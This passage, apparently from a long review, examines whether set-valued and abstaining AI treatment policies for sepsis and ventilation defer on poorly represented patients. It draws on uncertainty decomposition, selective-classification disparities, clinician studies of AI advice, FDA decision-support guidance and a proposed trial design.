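Missing measurements have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues carry the last known value forward and, if there is none, fill in the population average. The model therefore receives an average lactate value for a patient whose lactate has never been measured. Patients who have just arrived probably have the most gaps, so they may look most typical before the staff have learned much about them. Eghbali and colleagues also used averages for missing first values in their ventilation data.

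Continuous states avoid clustering, but a system that uses them can still make recommendations for poorly represented patients. Futoma and colleagues estimate what clinicians would do from the 100 most similar recorded states, which can be found for any patient, even if they differ greatly from the patient's own state. A neural network likewise gives an action value for any input, and Liu and colleagues expect such networks to do badly on outliers too.

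A direct remedy is to measure how far a patient is from the most similar patients in the data and abstain when that distance is over some limit. COMPOSER does something close to this, but it predicts sepsis and doesn't recommend treatments.

### One treatment when the records are nearly empty

The system may not abstain even when it has correctly placed a patient in a rare state. When no treatment passes the filter of five uses, Tang and colleagues allow only the most frequent one. Suppose a state has five recorded decisions, three for one treatment and one each for two others. The system then lists only the first treatment, however small its lead. The clinician sees the same output as in a state where data from hundreds of patients clearly favor one treatment.

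Other designs also give an answer in this situation. Sonabend-W and colleagues' policy keeps the usual treatment, and Eghbali and colleagues' ConformalDQN goes back to considering all 343 ventilator settings when none is familiar enough. All three systems detect a lack of support but still recommend a treatment. Abstaining would lower their recommendation coverage, but only where the recommendations had little support.

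List length can also be misleading. When Tang and colleagues sorted the sepsis states into four groups by their best achievable value, the healthier groups had longer lists on average. They suggest, plausibly, that the choice of treatment matters less for a stable patient, but a proportional margin would produce some of this pattern anyway. On their scale from −100 to +100, and ignoring discounting, a 5% margin allows a loss of 2.4 percentage points of survival for a patient with a 98% chance, but only 0.5 percentage points for a patient with a 60% chance. The sicker patient would get a shorter list even if the treatments differed by the same amount for both.

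Some severely ill patients are also poorly represented in the data. Liu and colleagues note that patients in septic shock make up only a small part of their data but receive most of the vasopressors. A clinician could easily read a short list of options for such a patient as a sign of strong evidence, when it may only reflect a small margin.

### Noise and lack of data

Doctors can be unsure about a patient because illness is unpredictable or because they have seen few similar cases. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and the second epistemic uncertainty. More patient records reduce only epistemic uncertainty, which is the kind that should make a system abstain on poorly represented patients.

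Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, separate the two for sepsis. Their network predicts a range of possible outcomes for each treatment, in the form of N quantiles y₁ to y_N. They also consider many plausible versions of the network, written θ, that fit the data. Then

lack of data = average over i of [ variance of yᵢ over θ ]

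noise = variance over i of [ average of yᵢ over θ ]

The uncertainty comes from a lack of data if the versions disagree about a quantile, and from noise if they agree on a wide spread of outcomes.

They first checked this in small simulated mazes. In a seven-by-seven grid with no randomness, they kept only about 1% of the data on moves from the central square, and the estimate for lack of data rose there as it should. In a second maze, wind had a 20% chance at each step of pushing the player off a cliff, and the noise estimate was highest where the wind could do the most harm.

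They then applied the method to a version of the AI Clinician's model. Only rarely visited states had high uncertainty from lack of data, and the most visited states mostly had little. A deferral rule would need this pattern, and the result is the closest these sepsis studies come to a direct test. But a rule based on this uncertainty could still miss some rarely visited states, because the finding doesn't establish that all of them had high uncertainty.

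Festor and colleagues also leave unclear which visits they counted. In the text they refer to visits in the patient records, but in the caption they refer to visits in simulated stays under the learned policy. If the caption is right, the result shows that uncertainty is low in states the policy often reaches, which may not be the states that are common in the records.

Festor and colleagues suggest showing clinicians a confidence score, but they did not build a deferral rule. They suggest that clinicians could concentrate on the patients with the lowest scores and leave the others "under the care" of the AI. An outlier in a common state could get a high score because the model does not distinguish them from the other patients in that state, and doctors would then pay them less attention.

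Joshi and colleagues made a similar split for their deferral method. In each of two test problems, they followed one sample case up to the first deferral, then simulated 10,000 continuations.

| Problem | Total uncertainty | From lack of data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 26.19 | 0.233 | 0.9% |
| Diabetes simulator | 3,418 | 34.16 | 1.0% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that noise was the main source of the uncertainty in both cases. This could suggest that the system defers on unpredictable patients rather than poorly represented ones. But two cases are very little evidence, neither comes from intensive care, and the percentages are less informative than they look.

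The invented table shows why. If every survival rate is equally likely before any data are collected, then after n patients have received a treatment, lack of data accounts for exactly 1/(n + 3) of the uncertainty about whether the next patient will survive.

| Treatment | Patients | Share from lack of data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.2% |
| C | 100 | 1% |
| D | 8 | 9% |
| E | 3 | 17% |
| Never tried | 0 | 33% |

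Even for a treatment that nobody has ever received, two thirds of the uncertainty comes from chance, so a system that deferred only when lack of data was the larger part would never defer. It is more useful to compare the uncertainty from lack of data with the difference between the treatments, because chance affects the outcome under either treatment and gives no reason to prefer one.

The split also describes what may happen after the deferral rather than its cause. Joshi and colleagues' rule compares average outcomes under 200 possible versions of the patient dynamics, and chance variation in individual outcomes averages out within each version. The system therefore defers either because the policy is clearly worse than the clinician or because the versions give conflicting results due to a lack of data.

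### Averages that hide a group

Statistical coverage is usually an average over all patients, so it can be 90% even if the lists for 2% of patients never contain a best treatment. The lists for the other patients would only need to contain one 91.8% of the time (0.98 × 0.918 = 0.90). Among 10,000 patients, that 2% is 200 people. The number could be as high as 1,000 if everyone else's lists always contained a best treatment.

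A simulation by Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues shows how far a group's success rate can fall below the average. Under a stricter criterion, which requires a list to contain all the best treatments, the conformal lists without random labels succeeded for 82% of patients. The rate was 100% for patients with one best treatment but only 72% for those with two tied for best. Patients with ties were the majority, so their lower rate reduced the average substantially. If they had made up only 2% of patients, it would have reduced the average by about half a percentage point.

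A designer can calibrate each group separately if the records show which group each patient belongs to. With eight or fewer calibration patients in a group, the method can guarantee 90% statistical coverage only by listing every treatment, which is reasonable for such a small group. ConformalDQN uses one threshold for all patients, and Eghbali and colleagues leave a threshold that adapts to the patient's condition to future work.

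Abstention can even worsen results for a small group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied models that classify photos, X-rays or text and abstain when their confidence is low. It used five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. In one, the model had to tell from a chest X-ray whether a patient had fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

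For each dataset, the team divided the cases by the right answer and by whether the clue was present. They trained the models in the usual way, without telling them about the groups, and then made them answer fewer and fewer cases. Average accuracy rose in all five datasets. This is what happened to the group with the lowest accuracy at the start:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy in the worst group as the model answered less |
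|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Even in MultiNLI, the gap between groups widened when the model went from answering everything to answering half. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group.

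Jones and colleagues also compared each model with an artificial reference that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions evenly over the groups. The worst group did substantially better under the reference. A second measure of confidence gave similar results.

Accuracy can fall when a model drops its least confident answers. Suppose a group has 100 patients, and the model is confidently wrong about 30, hesitantly wrong about 30, hesitantly right about 30 and confidently right about 10. Its accuracy is 40%. If it abstains on the 60 hesitant cases, only 10 of its 40 remaining answers are right, so its accuracy falls to 25%. Jones and colleagues analyse this using the margin of each answer (unrelated to the margin ζ), which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. When the margins follow a symmetric distribution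 of a common shape, abstaining always raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and always lowers it if it starts below.

None of their tasks involved choosing a treatment, but the severely ill patients in the mixed state above are in the same position. The model is wrong about them, yet it is confident because of the 950 other patients in that state. If the designer makes the system more cautious, it will first stop answering in states where the treatments look similar, and it will keep recommending the low dose for the severely ill.

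In their experiments, abstention improved accuracy in every group after they trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. This training requires knowing which group each case belongs to, so a hospital could do it for age, sex or diagnosis, but not for a group that nobody has recorded.

### When the lists do widen

Confidence-based methods answer these criticisms well if their intervals reflect the number of patients and the state preserves whatever makes a patient unusual. If treatment A in the invented table had eight survivors among ten patients instead of 320 among 400, its Wilson interval would run from 0.49 to 0.94, and hardly any alternative would be bad enough to drop. Liu and colleagues expect their lists to grow longer in the same way when there are few patients, although their statistical test weakens the effect.

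Sawarni and colleagues' method abstains where well-fitting rules disagree, so it should also tend to abstain on small groups of patients. A small group has little effect on how well a rule fits overall, so rules that differ only in how they treat that group will fit about equally well. But this works only if one of the candidate rules can single the group out, which a short decision tree may be unable to do.

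The HIV results of Joshi and colleagues are the best evidence that taking thin data into account improves decisions. When they ignored the lack of data by using one version of the patient dynamics instead of 200, the value fell by more than a third in one case and by about a quarter in the other. In the first case the simplified method also deferred more often, so the problem was which decisions it deferred. These values come from simulated patients. Joshi and colleagues also saw more deferral and more uncertainty when a drug had stopped working or the virus had become resistant. Those are clinically difficult situations, but they are not necessarily rare in the records.

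Their rule should defer on a patient unlike any in the records, but only at some settings. Suppose the policy and the clinician would choose different treatments and, with no data on either treatment, every survival rate is equally likely for each. The chance that the policy does worse by more than the deferral cost c is then (1 − c)²/2, which is 50% when c is zero. The system defers only when this chance exceeds the limit τ, so it never defers on such a patient if τ is 50% or more. If τ is 40%, it stops deferring on them once c exceeds about 11 percentage points of survival. Raising c to reduce the workload would therefore end deferrals on these patients while the system still defers where the policy is known to be much worse.

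The table summarises which kinds of rarity each rule can respond to.

| Method | Rare condition | Rare treatment | Small group in a common state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | No, lists one treatment in the sparsest states | Only below five uses | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Weakly, if it has its own state | If untried, or if outcomes were mixed | No |
| Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, greatest lower bound | Yes, with valid intervals | Yes, with valid intervals | If the measurements reveal the group |
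| Same study, conformal | No, one cut-off for everyone | No | No |
| Eghbali and colleagues | No, never abstains | Yes, unless every setting is rare | No |
| Joshi and colleagues | Yes, with low τ and c | Yes, with low τ | No |
| Sonabend-W and colleagues | Keeps the usual treatment | Yes | No |
| Sawarni and colleagues | If a candidate rule can isolate it | In part | If a candidate rule can isolate it |

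### How to test it

The published tests don't show whether deferrals fall on the right patients. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues give only a single deferral rate for trauma, 15%, in their main text. Eghbali and colleagues examined 5,942 atypical patients, about a fifth of the total, whom they defined as those with any first measurement in the top or bottom 1%. But they reported only the average predicted value for these patients, not how often the filter left no familiar setting. Their definition also misses patients whose measurements are each normal but form an unusual combination. And they randomly split all 29,270 patients into training and test groups, so many of the atypical ones were apparently in the training data.

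A better test would compare the deferral rate with the amount of similar data:

1. For each decision in the test group, measure the distance to the 100th most similar decision in the training data. Use the original measurements, before any clustering, and treat a missing value as missing.
2. Sort the decisions into ten equal groups, from the densest region of the data to the sparsest.
3. For each group, report the deferral rate, the length of the lists and how often the system used a fallback.
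4. Repeat this after sorting by how many of the 100 most similar patients received the recommended treatment, which tests for rare treatments.
5. Report the same figures by age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis.
6. Report the error rate among the decisions that the system did not defer, for each of these groups.

The last step is the hardest because nobody knows the right treatment. There are too few observed deaths to help much. In Sun and Tang's test group of about 2,760 stays, each tenth of the stays would include roughly 16 deaths, and a subgroup of 2% of them would include about three.

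Festor and colleagues' first maze suggests a way round this, which is to make a diagnosis rare on purpose. Researchers could pick a common diagnosis, remove 99% of its patients from the training data and retrain the system. They could then count an error whenever the retrained version recommends a treatment that the original version had ruled out for the same patient. If the system responds to missing data, it will defer far more often on this diagnosis, and errors among the remaining recommendations will stay rare. If the deferral rate hardly changes and errors increase, the system is not responding to the missing data. This would test only the response to scarce data, because the original version may be wrong too, for example because of hidden confounding.

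Measuring deferral rates does not require outcome data. Each of the 6,679 new trauma patients has 31 recorded characteristics, which is enough to sort the patients by density. A tenth of them would give a deferral rate accurate to within about three percentage points.

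## Whether clinicians decide better when given a set

Records can show how long a system's lists are and how often it defers, but not what a doctor does with a list. Every set-valued policy rests on the assumption that the clinician has information the model lacks and will use it to choose well. Milani Fard and Pineau wanted to leave room for judgement for the same reason.

The opposing view is that a list gives a busy doctor one more thing to work out. A single recommendation with reasons is quicker to read, and the doctor can check it as they would a colleague's suggestion.

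### How well the clinician has to choose

Suppose the state in the invented table contains two kinds of patient who respond differently to treatments A and B, and the model can't tell them apart.

| Patients | Share | Survival on A | Survival on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 60% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Second kind | 40% | 0.725 | 0.825 |
| All | 100% | 0.80 | 0.78 |

If everyone gets A, 80% survive. If clinicians choose from the list, 84% survive when they always recognise the kind of patient and pick accordingly, and 79% survive when they toss a coin. In general, the survival rate is 0.74 + 0.10 × q, where q is the probability that the clinician is right, so offering the list beats giving everyone A only if q is above 0.6.

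Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues derive a lower bound on a list's value by assuming only that experts choose better than chance. That assumption is not enough to justify the list, because a clinician who is right 55% of the time beats chance, yet patients would still do slightly better if everyone got A.

Clinicians shown a single recommendation can still use what they know, because they can reject it. A clinician who recognises the second kind of patient can give B even if the screen recommends another treatment. The list helps only if clinicians use their knowledge more often, or more accurately, when they see the alternatives.

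### Doctors shown a ranked list

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* comes closest to testing a set in intensive care. Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with data from 18,143 patients in MIMIC-IV. They noticed that it often gave several treatments similar values, and designed a display of alternatives for that reason. They then asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to treat four patients each while thinking aloud, with a different display for each patient:

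1. no advice
2. a single recommendation in words
3. the same, with a chart of the measurements that determined the patient's state
4. the recommendation with a bar chart of five treatments, ranked by estimated value and coloured by how often clinicians had used them

The study therefore tested single recommendations and a ranked list, but not abstention. The list also differed from a set-valued policy because it always had five entries, however good or bad they were.

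The form of the advice hardly affected the decisions. Clinicians chose the same treatment as the system about 42% of the time with each kind of advice, and 33% of the time without any. With only 24 decisions per condition, the 95% interval around 42% runs from about 24% to 61%, so the study could have missed a large effect. The researchers also picked patients for whom the system disagreed with usual practice.

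The results give some support to the view that a list adds work. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated cases 1.08 points harder with the list than with no advice. But they always saw the case without advice first and the list last, so tiredness or growing doubts about the system may explain part of the difference. They rated the explained recommendation 0.83 points more useful than the plain one. The list's usefulness score didn't differ significantly from either.

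Some doctors treated the ranking as an instruction. One saw which treatment had the highest score and concluded, "I'm gonna have to go with that." Another had wanted to restart vasopressors but switched to fluids after seeing how few clinicians had restarted them. Three other doctors worried that showing colleagues' choices would teach beginners common mistakes. Because the chart showed both each treatment's score and how often clinicians had chosen it, the study can't separate their effects.

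Half of the clinicians did what the researchers call negotiating. They might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or put off part of the advice until they saw how the patient responded. In effect, these clinicians turned a single recommendation into their own set of options, which weakens the case for giving them a set.

The guarantees behind a list also may no longer hold when doctors negotiate, because a doctor who takes the fluids from one entry and the vasopressor from another may give a combination that the system had excluded.

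Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, for example from an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to test the response to fluid. One said this would be better data than anything the algorithm had. This is good evidence that clinicians can get information that the model lacks. However, they couldn't examine patients in the study, so the study doesn't show whether that information would have helped them pick from the list.

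### One dose, with and without an explanation

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how single recommendations affected the exact doses doctors prescribed. In a computer-based experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for 16 patients. For some patients they saw no advice, and for others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI, or that dose with a chart explaining it. The table shows how far their doses with advice differed from those of doctors without it.

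| Information shown | Shift in fluids, mL per hour | Shift in vasopressor, mcg/kg per minute | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83 seconds |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 seconds |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 | 79 seconds |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 seconds |

The shifts were statistically significant for the AI's advice but not for other doctors' doses. The shifts are absolute differences, which can't be negative, so ordinary variation between doctors probably accounts for some of each figure.

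Explaining the recommended dose made no clear difference to how far doctors moved toward it. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful weren't more likely to follow the explained advice either, so the higher usefulness ratings in Sivaraman's study are weak evidence that explanations improve decisions.

The study did not test a set of doses from a policy, or a policy that abstained. Nagendran and colleagues note that the advice had no range or confidence bounds, and suggest that doctors might follow it more closely if it did. The closest thing to a set was the spread of other doctors' doses, which no model had screened to remove bad ones. Doctors took no longer to decide when shown one dose with an explanation than when given no advice, which fits the claim that such advice is quick to use. Nobody has measured how long doctors take with a list of doses.

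Outside intensive care, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar comparison with eight clinicians and the records of 40 patients. This comparison also included no advice, a single recommended dose, and a recommended dose with an explanation, but not a list of doses to choose from.

### Advice that is deliberately unsafe

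If a single recommendation is easy to check, doctors should catch the bad ones. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians treated six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they prescribed doses, saw a single recommendation with explanations, and could then change the doses. The researchers invented all the recommendations and made them unsafe for two of the six patients, with far too much or too little of a drug.

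The physicians were asked whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the dose automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% in the study's abstract also counts cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would have rejected the dose. For about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations, the physician neither stopped the dose nor asked for a senior opinion.

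Stopping a dose is not the same as ignoring it. The researchers also measured influence as

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A physician who first prescribes 100 mL per hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation, which gives an influence score of 0.25. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Some physicians may therefore have rejected a dangerous dose but still moved towards it, although those who moved most tended to ask for help.

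The explanations don't seem to have helped physicians check the advice. Eye-tracking worked for half of the physicians. Those physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more often at the explanations on it, or back at the patient's chart or monitor. One explanation described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, which is the information a list would give.

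These physicians had an easier task than users of a real system would. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports that other doctors who tried out the cases had 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels. Real errors can be subtler. For example, Ji and colleagues found overly aggressive treatment recommended for a patient recovering from surgery. Doctors can also do much worse outside their specialty. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

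Festor's study included neither sets of treatments nor abstentions. A set can include a harmful treatment or leave out the right one. A harmful dose might stand out next to a sensible one, or it might seem more acceptable. An omission is probably harder to notice, because the doctor has to think of a treatment that isn't on the screen.

### A game where players may choose only from the set

The best evidence that sets improve decisions comes from a computer game. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, recruited 1,600 people online to fight forest fires on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads partly at random. An AI trained on the game gives every burning tile a value, and the system stops the player from choosing tiles with low values.

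The rule for the set resembles a margin rule. The system rescales the values in each situation so that the worst action gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then keeps every action with

q(s, a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

where q is the rescaled value and W is a small random bonus. At ε = 0 the player almost always has to follow the AI, and at ε = 1 the player can put out any burning tile.

With ε at about 0.1, players choosing from the sets did 30% better than people playing alone and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The score is roughly the number of tiles lost, so for every 100 tiles that people lost on their own, the AI would have lost about 72 and players choosing from the sets about 70. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the AI, and the players' choices added a little.

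A well-chosen ε can hardly do worse than the player or the AI, because the two ends of its range match the player alone and the AI alone. Straitouri and colleagues find it with a search that tries the midpoints of two intervals, drops an interval if its results are too far below the best, and splits the rest in half. They prove that the search gets closer to the best ε as people play more games, because the average result changes smoothly with ε. Their proven limit on how fast the average can change is far too loose to be useful, since with their settings it allows a change of more than 10,000 points when ε moves by 0.01, in a game with 100 tiles. They ran the search with a much smaller limit.

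Straitouri and colleagues also cite earlier work on classification, including *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni and colleagues, 2024), in which people who had to choose from a set of labels did better than people alone or the classifier alone. Treatment, unlike classification, has no right answer to check against.

One lesson carries over to intensive care. A person can improve on a good model by choosing among its best options, even without understanding when the model is wrong. Several things don't carry over:

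- The AI learned by playing, so it could correct its mistakes. A list learned from hospital records may contain treatments like E.
- The players couldn't leave the set. A doctor can, and should if the list is wrong.
- The players and the AI saw the same forest, so the gain didn't come from private information. The game doesn't test the main argument for giving clinicians a list.
- The researchers collected 400 games for each value of ε. A hospital would have to try different margins on patients.

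The rescaling would also be a mistake when treatments are nearly equivalent. If five treatments had survival rates between 80.0% and 80.1%, the rule at ε = 0.1 would drop any that were more than 0.01 percentage points below the best, while Tang and colleagues' margin would keep all five.

### What clinicians make of silence

None of these experiments included an abstention, so there is no direct evidence of how intensive-care clinicians react to one. They could interpret a blank screen in several ways.

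When the system abstains because it has found too few similar patients, a doctor who is used to prompts could take its silence to mean that nothing needs to change. Faruq and Deoras (2026), who work for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describe a related error in their seminar slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. They divide automation bias, which is relying too much on a computer's suggestions, into following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared.

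Clinicians might also take an abstention as a warning that the patient is unusual. In Festor's simulation, physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. If abstentions had a similar effect, clinicians would ask for a senior doctor's help with the patients about whom the records contain the least information. That would be useful during the day, but less so at night when no senior doctor is free.

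The third possibility is that doctors see an abstention as a fault. In Sivaraman's study, one doctor was "rapidly losing faith" in the system after it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure wasn't low. Doctors might similarly lose trust in a system that often gave no recommendation, and then ignore it when it did have good advice.

The correct interpretation of an abstention depends on why the system abstained. The treatments may be equivalent, there may be too little data, or a laboratory result may not have arrived. The screen should therefore show the reason, which most of the methods could supply at least roughly.

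When Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues calculate the value of a policy, they replace an empty list with the full list of treatments, because both leave the whole decision to the clinician. But a clinician reading them on a screen could take the full list to mean that every treatment is acceptable and the empty list to mean that none is.

### Lists and single recommendations under FDA guidance

In the United States, the form of the advice also affects whether software counts as a medical device. A law of 2016 exempts some decision support for health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current, non-binding interpretation. It replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and FDA reissued it on 29 January. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

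1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports the professional's decision or gives recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software can meet the third criterion if it gives a list of treatment options, which may be ranked. FDA gives the example of a prioritised list for an abnormal heart rhythm. Software that gives a specific treatment output or directive fails the criterion. Under the 2026 version, however, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic. National Law Review notes that FDA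 doesn't explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

That gap matters for set-valued policies because they often list only one treatment. This may be because the alternatives are clearly worse or because they are too rare in the records to be listed, and only the first reason resembles FDA's exception.

FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software moves time-critical decisions from the third criterion, where the 2022 version had them, to the fourth. Faruq and Deoras explain that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the overall approach as unchanged and adds that FDA still hasn't clarified when a decision is time-critical.

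A list of sepsis treatments would therefore probably pass the third criterion and fail the fourth. Faruq and Deoras classify sepsis-alarm software as a device, partly because it supports time-critical decisions. A treatment system that analyses continuous readings from bedside monitors would also fail the first criterion. Offering several options is unlikely to exempt an intensive-care system from regulation.

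In preferring lists, the FDA also assumes that a list leaves the judgement to the doctor. But one doctor felt bound to take the top-ranked treatment, which suggests that a ranked list can work like a directive.

### The trial that would settle it

The missing experiment would give doctors the same cases with no advice, a single recommendation, a set of treatments, or a set from a system that sometimes abstains. The single recommendation should be the best-valued treatment from the same model, and the sets should be unranked. Each doctor would see all four conditions, and each case would appear in all four, in random order. The order should be random because the fixed order in Sivaraman's study makes its results hard to interpret.

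| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Single recommendation against no advice | Whether the model helps at all |
| Set against single recommendation | Whether a choice improves decisions, and what it costs in time |
| Set with abstention against set | Whether silence is better than a list based on few patients |
| Cases where the system abstains against the same cases without advice | Whether doctors carry on as they would have done, as the deferral methods assume |

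Some cases should depend on a detail that the doctor can find and the model can't, such as how the patient looks or what an ultrasound shows. If doctors with a set use that detail more often than doctors with a single recommendation, the main argument for sets is right. Other cases should include a harmful treatment in the set or leave out the right one. A separate panel of specialists would decide beforehand which treatments are acceptable for each case. The researchers would record how long doctors take to decide, when they ask for help, and when they choose a treatment outside the set. After each abstention, the researchers could ask the doctor what they thought it meant, and they could show half the doctors the reason for it.

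Such a trial is feasible. If each doctor treated 16 cases, four in each arm, 62 doctors would make about 250 decisions per arm, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 85% in acceptable treatments, if we ignore that decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. Nagendran and colleagues recruited 86 doctors for 16 cases each. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would take about 900 decisions per arm, or 225 doctors.

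If the system abstained on 15% of cases, 86 doctors would see only about 52 abstentions in total, so the researchers would have to include more cases where it abstains than a real ward would produce.

A trial on patients would have to be much larger. In the invented table, narrowing the five treatments to A and B might raise survival from 78% to 79%, and detecting that rise would take about 26,000 patients in each arm.
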